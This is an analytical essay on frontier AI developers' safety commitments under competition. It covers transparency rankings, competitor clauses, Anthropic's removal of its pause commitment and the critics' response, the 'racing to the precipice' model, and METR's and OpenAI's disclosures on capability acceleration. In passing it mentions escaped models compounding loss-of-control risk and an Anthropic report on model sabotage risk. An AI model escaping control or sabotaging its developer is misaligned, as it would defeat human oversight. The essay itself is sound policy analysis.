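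Comparing the same companies across the two years removes the effect of the newcomers but not of the stricter test. The average score of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta fell from 44.5 in 2023 to about 38 in 2025. Amazon improved greatly from a very low score, and AI21 Labs, a smaller Israeli developer, rose from 25 to 66. Some of the leaders have therefore become more secretive despite publishing.

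Some of the decline is real regardless of the scoring method. In 2024 OpenAI told the researchers which company supplied its computing power, but in 2025 it didn't. Meta published a technical report for its Llama 2 model but none for Llama 4. Companies also became less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 74% of the companies approached in 2024 agreed to submit reports, compared with 30% in 2025.

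This is good evidence against a general race towards openness, but weaker evidence about safety. Much of the index concerns training data, computing power and how people use the models. A developer may withhold this information because authors are suing over copyright or because competitors could use it, while still improving its tests for biological weapons.

Results on the items closer to safety were mixed. Twelve of the thirteen companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four had tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. Eight described how they protect their model weights from theft, and Wan and colleagues say that some companies disclosed this for the first time because of the index. Researchers can evidently get companies to disclose more by asking them directly and publishing the answers, at least when the companies agree to take part.

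### Who would reward the winner?

Sceptics of the race to the top ask why a company would want to win it. Pressure from customers may be one reason. The three highest scorers on the 2025 index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want more information because they take on some of the risk when they build a product on someone else's model. IBM, which scored 95, advertises its models as trustworthy enough for companies to use.

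But business customers may care about different risks. They can be sued if a model was trained on pirated books or discriminates against job applicants, while the victims of a biological attack would mostly be other people. IBM had the highest score in the index's history but had no framework for severe risks on METR's list. Its customers seem to have rewarded openness without demanding a plan for catastrophes.

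Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which are among the largest developers, all finished in the middle of the 2025 index. Wan and colleagues think such companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a very high one. If so, rankings could push careless companies to reach a respectable level without giving the leaders a reason to go further.

Employees may choose to work for the company with the better plan, but the evidence for this is limited. A framework can also put pressure on the company that wrote it, as Anthropic's did, but a rival can publish a similar document without promising anything that would delay a release.

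Regulators have the clearest influence on what companies write. Wan and colleagues trace Google's decision to cover harmful manipulation to Europe's Code of Practice, which names such manipulation as a systemic risk. Other American developers also published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached.

Regulators don't always get companies to publish. Mistral, which is based in France and signed the European code, had no public framework in July 2026. The code encourages companies to consider publishing their documentation but doesn't require it, so a company can comply by giving regulators information that its competitors never see.

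## What happens to published commitments when rivals are less careful?

Safeguards take time and money, so a developer that keeps a strict promise can fall behind a rival that never made one. Several companies have therefore written competitor clauses into their safety frameworks, which let them change their safeguards in response to what rivals do. In the GovAI policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six of thirteen published frameworks compared the company's own risks with those of competing models. The six were from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

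Anthropic had a narrow clause from the start that permitted it to relax safeguards, and widened it in October 2024. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their own clauses in February 2025, and OpenAI followed in April. Such clauses spread through much of the industry in about six months.

### What the clauses allow

OpenAI's clause is the most explicit about lowering safeguards. It applies only if OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's current clause instead describes when Anthropic will do more than it otherwise plans to. The table compares these two with the Google DeepMind and Meta clauses that Williams and colleagues quote.

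| Company and version | Trigger | What may change | What the company must disclose | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower its safeguards against that danger | The change itself, and evidence that OpenAI is still more protective than the rival | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse the decision |
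| Anthropic, July 2026 | Anthropic clearly leads, or all its close rivals have strong safeguards | Anthropic must meet a higher standard, and delay its models if necessary | A comparison with rivals, if it uses them to justify going ahead when industry-wide risk is high | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and trust must also approve if the comparison is a major factor |
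| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Its model is no more capable than public models with weaker security | It may lower the recommended security for model weights | Nothing specified in the clause | Not specified in the clause |
| Meta, February 2025 | An attack could happen without Meta's model | The model doesn't count as reaching Meta's critical threshold | Nothing specified in the clause | Not specified in the clause |

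Microsoft and Amazon are vaguer. Microsoft considers how much a model adds to existing tools, including models with public weights. Amazon considers whether a model gives an attacker more help than "existing tools", which might include other companies' models.

Before OpenAI can use its clause, it must also judge that lowering the safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. But rivals can affect its decisions even if it never uses the clause, because the Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from similar models that other companies have already released when judging whether a model's safeguards are good enough. OpenAI promises a public acknowledgement only when it formally adjusts its requirements.

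In two situations, Anthropic promises to delay models that cross its threshold for automated AI research. First, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. Second, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

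Neither promise to delay covers a close race against a careless rival, the case in which Anthropic would be under most pressure. In that case, it promises only to follow its own plans and disclose more. It must compare itself with its rivals, explain what benefits it expects from continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. Anthropic announced in November that it had met the research threshold, so the promises to delay may already matter. Whether they apply depends on what Anthropic knows about its competitors, and it admits that it often won't know enough.

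Competitor clauses can't override the law. Under California's SB 53, a developer can't disregard dangerous information from its model just because a rival's chatbot also provides it. Europe's Code of Practice is less clear. Williams and colleagues think it lets a company consider public models when deciding how securely to store its own, but they aren't sure it allows the same reasoning for other safeguards.

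### When the marginal-risk argument holds

The clauses rest on the idea of marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what already exists. Marginal risk is usually easier to estimate than total risk, because catastrophes are rare and there is little data on them. A company can compare its model with baselines such as human ability, the tools available in a past year, its own previous model, or a competitor's model. Williams and colleagues think the method is generally sensible but doubt that a competitor's model is a good baseline.

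OpenAI measures a model's dangerous abilities against the tools available in 2021, but its competitor clause lets it consider rivals' current models when it decides how strong the safeguards must be.

The argument for relaxing safeguards when rivals lack them works best for deliberate misuse. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models and a terrorist group can use any of them. If one company has no safeguards, the group will choose its model, and the other four companies' safeguards won't prevent the attack. Lowering them would save money without making anyone less safe. Biologists sometimes argue similarly that one more laboratory working on a widely studied virus may add little risk, but regulators supervise those laboratories closely. The comparison with airlines is less favourable to the argument, since no regulator would let an airline relax its safety measures because a competitor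 had killed more passengers.

To make the argument, a company must first establish that the rival's model has crossed a threshold and that the rival's safeguards are weaker. Anthropic couldn't say for certain whether even its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold. Outsiders may also easily underestimate a competitor's safeguards, because companies keep many of them secret and different methods can provide equally good protection.

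Even if both facts are right, Williams and colleagues list three further conditions for misuse. Attackers must know about the less protected model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing by using two models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. For example, an attacker may know only the most famous chatbot, so that company's safeguards would matter a good deal. Attackers might also combine models that are good at different parts of a task.

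The argument is weaker for accidents. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, the number of victims depends on how many people use it, and another company's chatbot with the same fault will add more victims. The argument is weakest for loss of control, because every additional model that might escape adds to the risk. Several escaped models might also make each other more dangerous.

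### How small increases add up

A simple calculation shows how reasonable-looking decisions can add up to a large risk. Suppose each of five developers has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe this year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%.

One developer then relaxes a safeguard, which raises its own risk to 1.5%. The total becomes

1 − 0.985 × 0.99⁴ = 5.4%.

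The developer has added less than half a percentage point and can plausibly call the change small. If the other four do the same, the total reaches 7.3%. If all five then relax their safeguards by the same amount twice more, each has a risk of 2.5% and the total is

1 − 0.975⁵ = 11.9%.

The danger has more than doubled, although none of the fifteen decisions added more than half a point.

Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" path, after the frog that supposedly doesn't notice its water slowly heating up. The total rises unnoticed because each developer compares its decision with the level the others have just reached. A fixed limit would prevent this. If the five had agreed to keep the total within one point of the original 4.9%, the third decision would have broken the agreement. But somebody would have to track the total, and no single company is responsible for doing so.

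The other path is sudden. Suppose one developer abandons most of its safeguards and its own risk jumps to 5%, while the other four stay at 1%, making the total 8.7%. If the other four then let their own risks rise to 4%, the total reaches 19.3%, even though each is still more careful than the first developer. Williams and colleagues describe this as a race to the bottom in which the least responsible company sets the standard for everyone.

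OpenAI's clause would forbid that response if OpenAI accepted this arithmetic, because the overall risk would clearly have risen. But if OpenAI believed that attackers would always choose the least protected model, it could conclude that the overall risk was unchanged. The clause's protection of the public therefore depends on which description of the risk OpenAI adopts, and the second would restrict OpenAI less.

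A company that lowers its safety standards to match its rivals also takes a legal risk. If it once recognized a danger and protected people from it, it can't easily claim later that the danger was unforeseeable. Blaming competitors wouldn't always help either. In some places, when a worker inhaled asbestos at several mines, courts have held each employer liable even if exposure at the other mines would have been enough to make the worker ill.

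### Why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause training or delay releasing models whenever its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The only exception was an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and Anthropic had to consult governments first. In October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception so that it could lower its requirements if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger and lobby the US government to act.

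The February 2026 rewrite removed the commitment. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start with strong future safeguards that it could lower if competitors were less careful, but now starts with weaker ones that it will strengthen if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic kept the protections already in place, but made protecting model weights against state-backed thieves a recommendation for the whole industry.

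Anthropic also removed an earlier warning point, which a model would cross if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. The company would then have had to explain how it had reduced the risk of misalignment. This requirement was close to taking effect. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had said that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the warning point, but that ruling out a crossing was "becoming increasingly difficult". That finding can't have been the original reason for the rewrite, because Karnofsky had begun pushing for it a year earlier. Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

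Anthropic said it rewrote the policy because its tests gave ambiguous results, governments were acting slowly, and no company could build the strongest safeguards alone. The old policy could therefore have forced Anthropic to stop because of evidence that convinced nobody else. The company considered defining the higher safety levels so they would be easy to meet, but decided this would go against the policy's purpose.

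Anthropic also argues that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". In an interview that Mowshowitz quotes, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training models.

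The argument depends on how others would respond to a pause. Williams and Freund think a pause could have shown convincingly that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have led others to act. They doubt a risk report would have the same effect, even one that called the risk unacceptable. Karnofsky thinks that in the present political climate, a pause would make Anthropic look alarmist and make it easier for its rivals to raise money and recruit. He also thinks a company can propose a truce more persuasively from the front of the race than after dropping out.

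### Did the old rule distort risk assessment?

Karnofsky's other main argument was that Anthropic would write franker risk reports once an unwelcome finding no longer meant shutting down. He had felt strong pressure to find that the models were below the higher thresholds.

The record since February is mixed. In November, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research. The old policy could have obliged it to stop after a similar finding, so the company might well have resisted reaching that conclusion. But METR still found in its May and November reviews that Anthropic's account of automated research was more reassuring than the evidence justified, so the company evidently had other reasons to sound reassuring, even without the penalty for bad news.

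Williams and Freund accept that the old system created bad incentives. In their view, Anthropic could have kept its commitment and either paused, which would have meant falling behind, or relied on its competitor clause, which would have tempted it to understate the risk it was adding. Or it could drop the commitment and explain why, as it did. They were unhappy with the rewrite at first but came to prefer it to the alternatives, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

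They also identify commitments it could have made regardless of what its competitors did, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain level of ability. These would have been a small burden, so competitive pressure doesn't explain their absence.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Some critics worried that Anthropic had announced it would be the first to defect in a prisoner's dilemma, a game theory problem in which two parties would both benefit from restraint but each is tempted to abandon it. Suppose a developer gets 3 points if both it and its rival pause, 1 if both race, 4 if it races alone and 0 if it pauses alone. Each developer scores higher by racing, whatever its rival does, but an agreement to pause would raise both from 1 point to 3. If the AI race works this way, a company that says in advance that it won't pause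 alone may make such an agreement harder to reach.

Karnofsky thinks the comparison is wrong. He believes some companies close behind the leaders would treat a leader's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. He wouldn't want Anthropic to continue with high-risk systems if the whole industry might stop, but he doesn't think an industry-wide stop is likely enough to justify a promise to pause alone.

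His reason is consistent with the race being a prisoner's dilemma. In the example, a rival would also take advantage of a pause, since it would get 4 points by racing and only 3 by pausing too. The race would not be a prisoner's dilemma if some companies preferred a race to an industry-wide pause, perhaps because they don't believe the danger is serious. Karnofsky may think this is true of some of Anthropic's rivals, but he doesn't say so directly or name any.

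Anthropic attributes the rewrite to a "collective action problem", which is closer to the critics' description. The difference matters because a conditional promise could help if rivals would accept restraint as long as everyone else did, but only a government could stop rivals that want to race regardless. Anthropic has made such a promise by offering to match competitors that can show they have contained the risk. Karnofsky expects the promises about competitors to do little good or harm, largely because Anthropic can't see enough of what its rivals are doing.

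### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI policy closely, believes Anthropic broke its word but was right to admit it, and to do so early instead of just before releasing a model. He still thinks a company should face consequences for breaking its word, even when the new decision is sensible, because otherwise people have little reason to believe its next promise.

Much of the dispute is about how firm the commitment was. Anthropic had always reserved the right to change its policy. But when a critic complained that the first version didn't make clear when the company would pause, Evan Hubinger, one of Anthropic's senior safety researchers, replied that the conditions were "very clear". He also accused the critic of not having read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that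 the policy was binding. Hubinger maintains he meant only that the conditions were clear, not that they could never change.

Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who considers the new policy an improvement, conceded that the original text and many employees' statements had made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they were. He called this poor judgement, including on his own part. He also accepted that the policy had played some part in recruiting people who cared about safety, though he thought Anthropic's talk of not pushing the frontier had mattered more.

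The old competitor clause doesn't fully answer the charge. Mowshowitz points out that it applied only when a rival had crossed a dangerous threshold or was about to, whereas Anthropic is now willing to cross one first. He is largely right, though Anthropic still promises to delay if it is clearly ahead in automating research. That promise doesn't apply in a close race, so Anthropic could be the first to cross the threshold without having made a strong argument for safety.

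Mowshowitz also fears that developers will use their rivals' behaviour to excuse almost any risk, and that Anthropic has made other companies less willing to accept costs for safety. Chris Painter of METR worried that without fixed points at which Anthropic had to stop, danger might rise slowly without ever setting off an alarm, a concern similar to GovAI's "boiling frog".

Hardly any of these critics thought Anthropic should have paused just because it had said it would. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and said Anthropic should never have published it. He does want the company to stop building more powerful models and campaign for a general pause, but for other reasons. The critics and the company therefore agree more than the angry tone suggests. They mainly disagree about whether Anthropic should have known from the start that it couldn't keep the promise, and about how much anyone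 should trust it now.

### The November 2026 statement

The accusation reached a much larger audience on 18 November, the day before Anthropic began selling shares to the public. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public while it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The Center for AI Safety organized the statement and reported in its newsletter that it had more than 1,000 signatories within a week (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #86*).

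The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart, the psychologist Steven Pinker, Nate Soares of MIRI and Guillaume Verdon, better known online as Beff Jezos. In *‘Not a safe AI company’*, Constantin (2026) identifies Verdon with e/acc, a movement that wants AI to develop faster. People with such different aims are unlikely to all want Anthropic to restore its commitment to pause. Some may object to the weaker safeguards, and others to the company's political influence or the laws it supports.

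Anthropic announced the February 2026 change with a long explanation, and Karnofsky answered objections in public, so "quietly" doesn't fit it. The signatories don't say which pledges they mean, though, so they may also have smaller revisions in mind. They acknowledge that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but say they single out Anthropic because only it presents itself as a safety company. A company that publishes ambitious promises can therefore attract more criticism than one that made none.

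There is no sign that the statement hurt Anthropic financially. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks, the company raised more than $81 billion in the largest share offering ever. If investors had feared that broken safety promises would damage the business, the offering should have been harder to sell. But nobody knows how much it would have raised if Anthropic had kept its original policy.

### What rivals have done since

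Williams and Freund warned in March that other companies might use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. The clearest changes since then have been toward more caution. Google DeepMind made its framework stricter in April, and OpenAI paused some of its training twice and called for mandatory safety documentation.

But these changes don't show that Anthropic's decision had no effect. OpenAI was responding to its own incidents and might have done less without them. According to the Future of Life Institute's panel, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also loosened their promises to pause. Some of this came before Anthropic's rewrite, since OpenAI had added its competitor clause ten months earlier. A better test will be whether OpenAI's rewritten framework keeps the promise to halt development at the Critical level.

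No developer appears to have publicly used a competitor clause to lower its safeguards. When OpenAI decided that Astra had reached the Critical level, it said the model needed stronger safeguards. But outsiders would probably learn of a formal adjustment only if OpenAI made it, because OpenAI has promised to announce any such change. Meta could cite a rival's equally capable model as its reason for deciding that its own model wasn't critical, and the public might see only that the model had passed.

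Anthropic has meanwhile shown that it can pause without having promised to. In April, Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he had been wrong if the company ever paused for an extended period at real cost to itself. In November, Anthropic announced a pause in releases. The pause probably reduces its sales, but it is recent and doesn't stop Anthropic from developing models or using them internally. The old commitment would have required the company to put adequate safeguards in place or publicly justify an exception before resuming. Now its leaders can largely decide for themselves when to resume.

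## Does revealing capabilities to rivals make a race safer or more dangerous?

Anthropic has promised to delay some models if it clearly leads its rivals, but it admits that it often won't know whether it is ahead. Developers could reduce that uncertainty by publishing how capable their models are and how fast those models are improving. A company that learned it was far ahead might slow down, but one that learned a rival was right behind it might cut its safety work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) used a simple mathematical model to analyse this problem and concluded that information about capabilities generally makes a race more dangerous, though with exceptions that matter for today's companies.

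### A race in which safety costs speed

In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score finishes first, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works.

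A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility between the teams. The team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, its rival can overtake it only by setting its own safety slightly below *s* − *d*. The rival then wins and succeeds with a probability of about *s* − *d*. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the rival. The rival therefore stays behind as long as

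*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *d*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

The leader can maintain a safety level of *d*/*e*, its lead divided by the hostility between the teams, or complete safety if that figure is above 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. With a lead of 0.2 and hostility of 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If hostility falls to 0.5, the safety level rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. Information is therefore most dangerous when it shows two hostile teams that they are almost level, since a lead of 0.05 with hostility of 1 leaves a 95% chance of disaster.

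### What happens when teams know less

Armstrong and colleagues compare the case where teams know each other's capabilities with two others, one where each team knows only its own capability and one where no team knows any, including its own. They assume that every capability from 0 to some maximum, *µ*, is equally likely. A team that drops all its precautions can make up for the largest possible difference in capability if *µ* is 1, but only half of that difference if *µ* is 2, so cutting safety gains it less when *µ* is higher.

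Ignorance makes teams careful because they can't tell whether a small cut in safety would change the result. If two teams are fully hostile and *µ* is 1, a team that cuts its safety level, *s*, by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by one percentage point, and each extra win is worth *s* to it. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, the cut only makes its own AI more dangerous. The gain is 0.01 × *s* and the loss is 0.01 × ½, so the two balance when *s* is 0.5.

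The table applies the paper's formulas to two teams and gives the chance of disaster in each case.

| Hostility (*e*) | Maximum capability (*µ*) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Each team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The race is safest in every row when teams know no one's capabilities, not even their own. If teams already know their own capabilities, revealing them to each other reduces the danger in the second row, where the teams are less hostile and cutting safety gains them a lot, but increases it in the last two. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak, but a weak team seldom wins if capabilities vary widely. When capabilities are public, even a very strong team takes large risks if its rival is almost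 as strong.

In the paper's abstract, Armstrong and colleagues state without qualification that danger increases as teams learn more about themselves and each other, but they later say that public information can be safer than private information. They suggest encouraging teams to share information when that is the case, and to keep secrets when hostility is high or capability matters more.

More competitors also make public information more dangerous, because they tend to narrow the gap between the best two teams. In the first row, five teams that knew one another's capabilities would face an 83% chance of disaster instead of 67%.

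### The assumptions behind the result

Nobody can measure *e* or *µ* for the real industry, so we can't use the model to tell which row of the table describes it. The model's assumptions still help show when disclosure would be dangerous.

The safest case, complete ignorance, no longer applies. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought it was close to reality, because researchers knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers now test their models constantly and know a good deal about their own progress. For a developer considering publication, the relevant comparison is between the last two columns of the table, and the model has no general result on which is safer.

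The model also treats each team's capability as fixed, so a team can learn about its rival's abilities but can't copy them. Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the paper, considered copying in a later one, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He thought openness about safety methods and goals was probably beneficial. He was more worried about openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities, because it could bring competitors closer together just as they approached very advanced AI. The leader might then be unable to win if it used any safety measure that took time. His concern was that openness would shrink the gap between teams (*d* in the model), whereas the earlier paper examined what happens when everyone knows the size of that gap.

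Adding luck to the model would also change the result. In the model, the team with the higher score always wins, so a leader can work out exactly how careful it can be without losing. If luck also affected who finished first, two evenly matched teams would gain less from a small cut in safety, but a team far behind would have more reason to cut safety, since it would have some chance of winning.

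Finally, the teams in the model can't use what they learn to make an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this limit and warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. In November 2026, OpenAI said it was revealing how fast its models were improving because it hoped for an agreement, while Anthropic kept much of its own evidence secret.

### What METR could say about Anthropic's speed

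From August to October 2026, METR studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR, but it provided free use of its models for the study.

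METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain and wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Its main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

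The estimate was sensitive to METR's methods. Other reasonable choices gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that the 1.4 figure was lower either because the index had underrated Anthropic's earlier models or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) highlights that METR had also seen no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further.

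The public got these conclusions without much of the evidence, because Anthropic had redacted it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company as saying it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

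The redactions didn't hide how fast Anthropic was progressing. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study and hadn't seen the private version. The day after the public version came out, Cotra (2026) used it to argue, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Anthropic made an announcement about the threshold four days later.

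Rivals could also learn something from the few data points that METR was allowed to publish. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, used a Claude model to redraw METR's graph, then compared dates to guess which public models were related to some of the unnamed ones. dprkay suspected that much of the rise came from a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a more moderate acceleration. A competitor with its own analysts could presumably infer at least as much.

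Outsiders found it much harder to judge why Anthropic had sped up. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of short posts that a pseudonymous writer began that year, offers an explanation in which AI help matters much less. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before answering, and Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. The writer suggests that both companies got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, but Anthropic got it later. METR itself thought factors other than AI had probably contributed to the late-2025 acceleration.

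The cause of the faster progress matters because Anthropic's threshold requires automation to be a likely reason for it. The cause also affects what rivals should expect: if Anthropic was catching up on a known method, its advantage may be temporary, but if its models are doing more and more of its research, its lead could keep growing. The redacted evidence might help to show which explanation is right.

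In terms of the race model, Anthropic revealed roughly how fast it was moving but redacted the details that could have helped others catch up. This is reasonable for a careful leader, since a smaller lead leaves less room for safety, but a leader that cared only about profit would have redacted the same details.

### OpenAI publishes its perplexity record

On 22 November, just over two weeks after METR's report, OpenAI made a large disclosure of its own when its chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's internal record of its models' improvement at predicting text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most recent AI techniques use an intelligence that comes from a much simpler process, training a model to predict a huge amount of text. He therefore considers improvement at prediction the key to following AI progress. He concedes that publishing the record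 "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but thinks developers need shared safety measures urgently enough to justify it. He hopes the figures will help companies agree on common limits.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigns to "chocolate". The tester repeats this for each token (a word or part of a word) in a long text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results. The average is called log-perplexity, or pretraining loss when the model has had only its initial training on text.

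*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, while OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. A score of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%, and a score of 0.8 means about 45%. Over the period of this seemingly small improvement, OpenAI's models went from fluent conversation to expert work on cybersecurity and results on open mathematical problems.

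Two days after the disclosure, METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis of the 13 models in the record. Cotra and colleagues fitted two straight lines that met in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. OpenAI would have needed about four and a half years to lower it by 0.1 at the earlier rate, but would need less than eight months at the later rate. The fit excludes an unreleased model that OpenAI had also plotted, so the result doesn't depend on it.

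### How much the sevenfold figure shows

The ratio is high partly because OpenAI's base models had improved slowly before. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. If log-perplexity had fallen twice as fast in those years, the later rate would have been only about three and a half times the earlier one.

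gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks that publicly known events could explain most of the jump. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, its president, then described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research coming together. According to gw, OpenAI may have fixed its old problems, applied the improvements that had piled up in the meantime, and then used computing power it already had to train much larger models. Progress of that kind could slow down once the company had caught up with where it should have been. gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, but thinks METR should have mentioned it as the obvious explanation to beat.

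The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape could be an artefact of how it was measured. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the test used a small amount of text.

Broader measures of ability don't show the same sudden break. METR suggested a reason in December, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, so base models could improve quickly at prediction without an equal jump in finished models' scores. METR presented this as a hypothesis in a research note, which it had checked less thoroughly than its usual reports.

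Perplexity also doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with about the same pretraining loss. Their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A rival that saw only their loss would have thought they were about equally capable.

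OpenAI's competitors still learned something useful. Raschka welcomed the record as rare confirmation from a secretive developer that pretraining still works. A company deciding whether to spend its next billion dollars on pretraining or reinforcement learning now had more reason to choose pretraining. Raschka also wanted the scores plotted against the computing power OpenAI used. Without that, competitors can't tell how much of the gain came from larger training runs and how much from better methods, so they don't know what they would have to copy.

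### Why companies' scores are hard to compare

The race model assumes that teams can measure the gap between them. OpenAI and Anthropic can't do this by comparing perplexity, because each uses its own tokeniser (the program that divides text into tokens) and its own test text.

Suppose two models each give the word "unbelievable" a probability of 1 in 8. The first model's tokeniser treats the word as one token, so the model's log-perplexity is the natural logarithm of 8, or 2.08. The second model's tokeniser splits the word into "un", "believ" and "able", and the model gives each token a probability of 1 in 2. These multiply to 1 in 8, so the two models predicted the word equally well. But the second model's log-perplexity is averaged over three tokens, which makes it the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.69, so it looks like a much better predictor.

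This happens with real models. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per token. A simple comparison would make Anthropic look further ahead than it is. OpenAI staff quickly replied that the difference is easy to correct. In the example, dividing each model's total by the word's 12 letters gives 0.17 per letter for both.

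A change of tokeniser can also distort one company's record over time. OpenAI introduced a new tokeniser with GPT-4o. The company says an extended version has 201,088 different tokens, about twice as many as GPT-4's. A larger set contains longer tokens, each of which is harder to predict. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the change, in which case its chart would understate the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o.

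No calculation can make models' prediction scores comparable if they were measured on different texts. Computer code, for instance, may be easier to predict than a novel because it repeats many standard phrases. OpenAI tests its models on its own private code. In a conversation quoted in *GPT 4.5*, its staff call this code a very good test because they know it isn't publicly available, so a model can't have memorized it from the internet. But because the code is private, Anthropic and Google can't test their models on it. An independent evaluator could solve this problem by testing every company's models on the same secret text.

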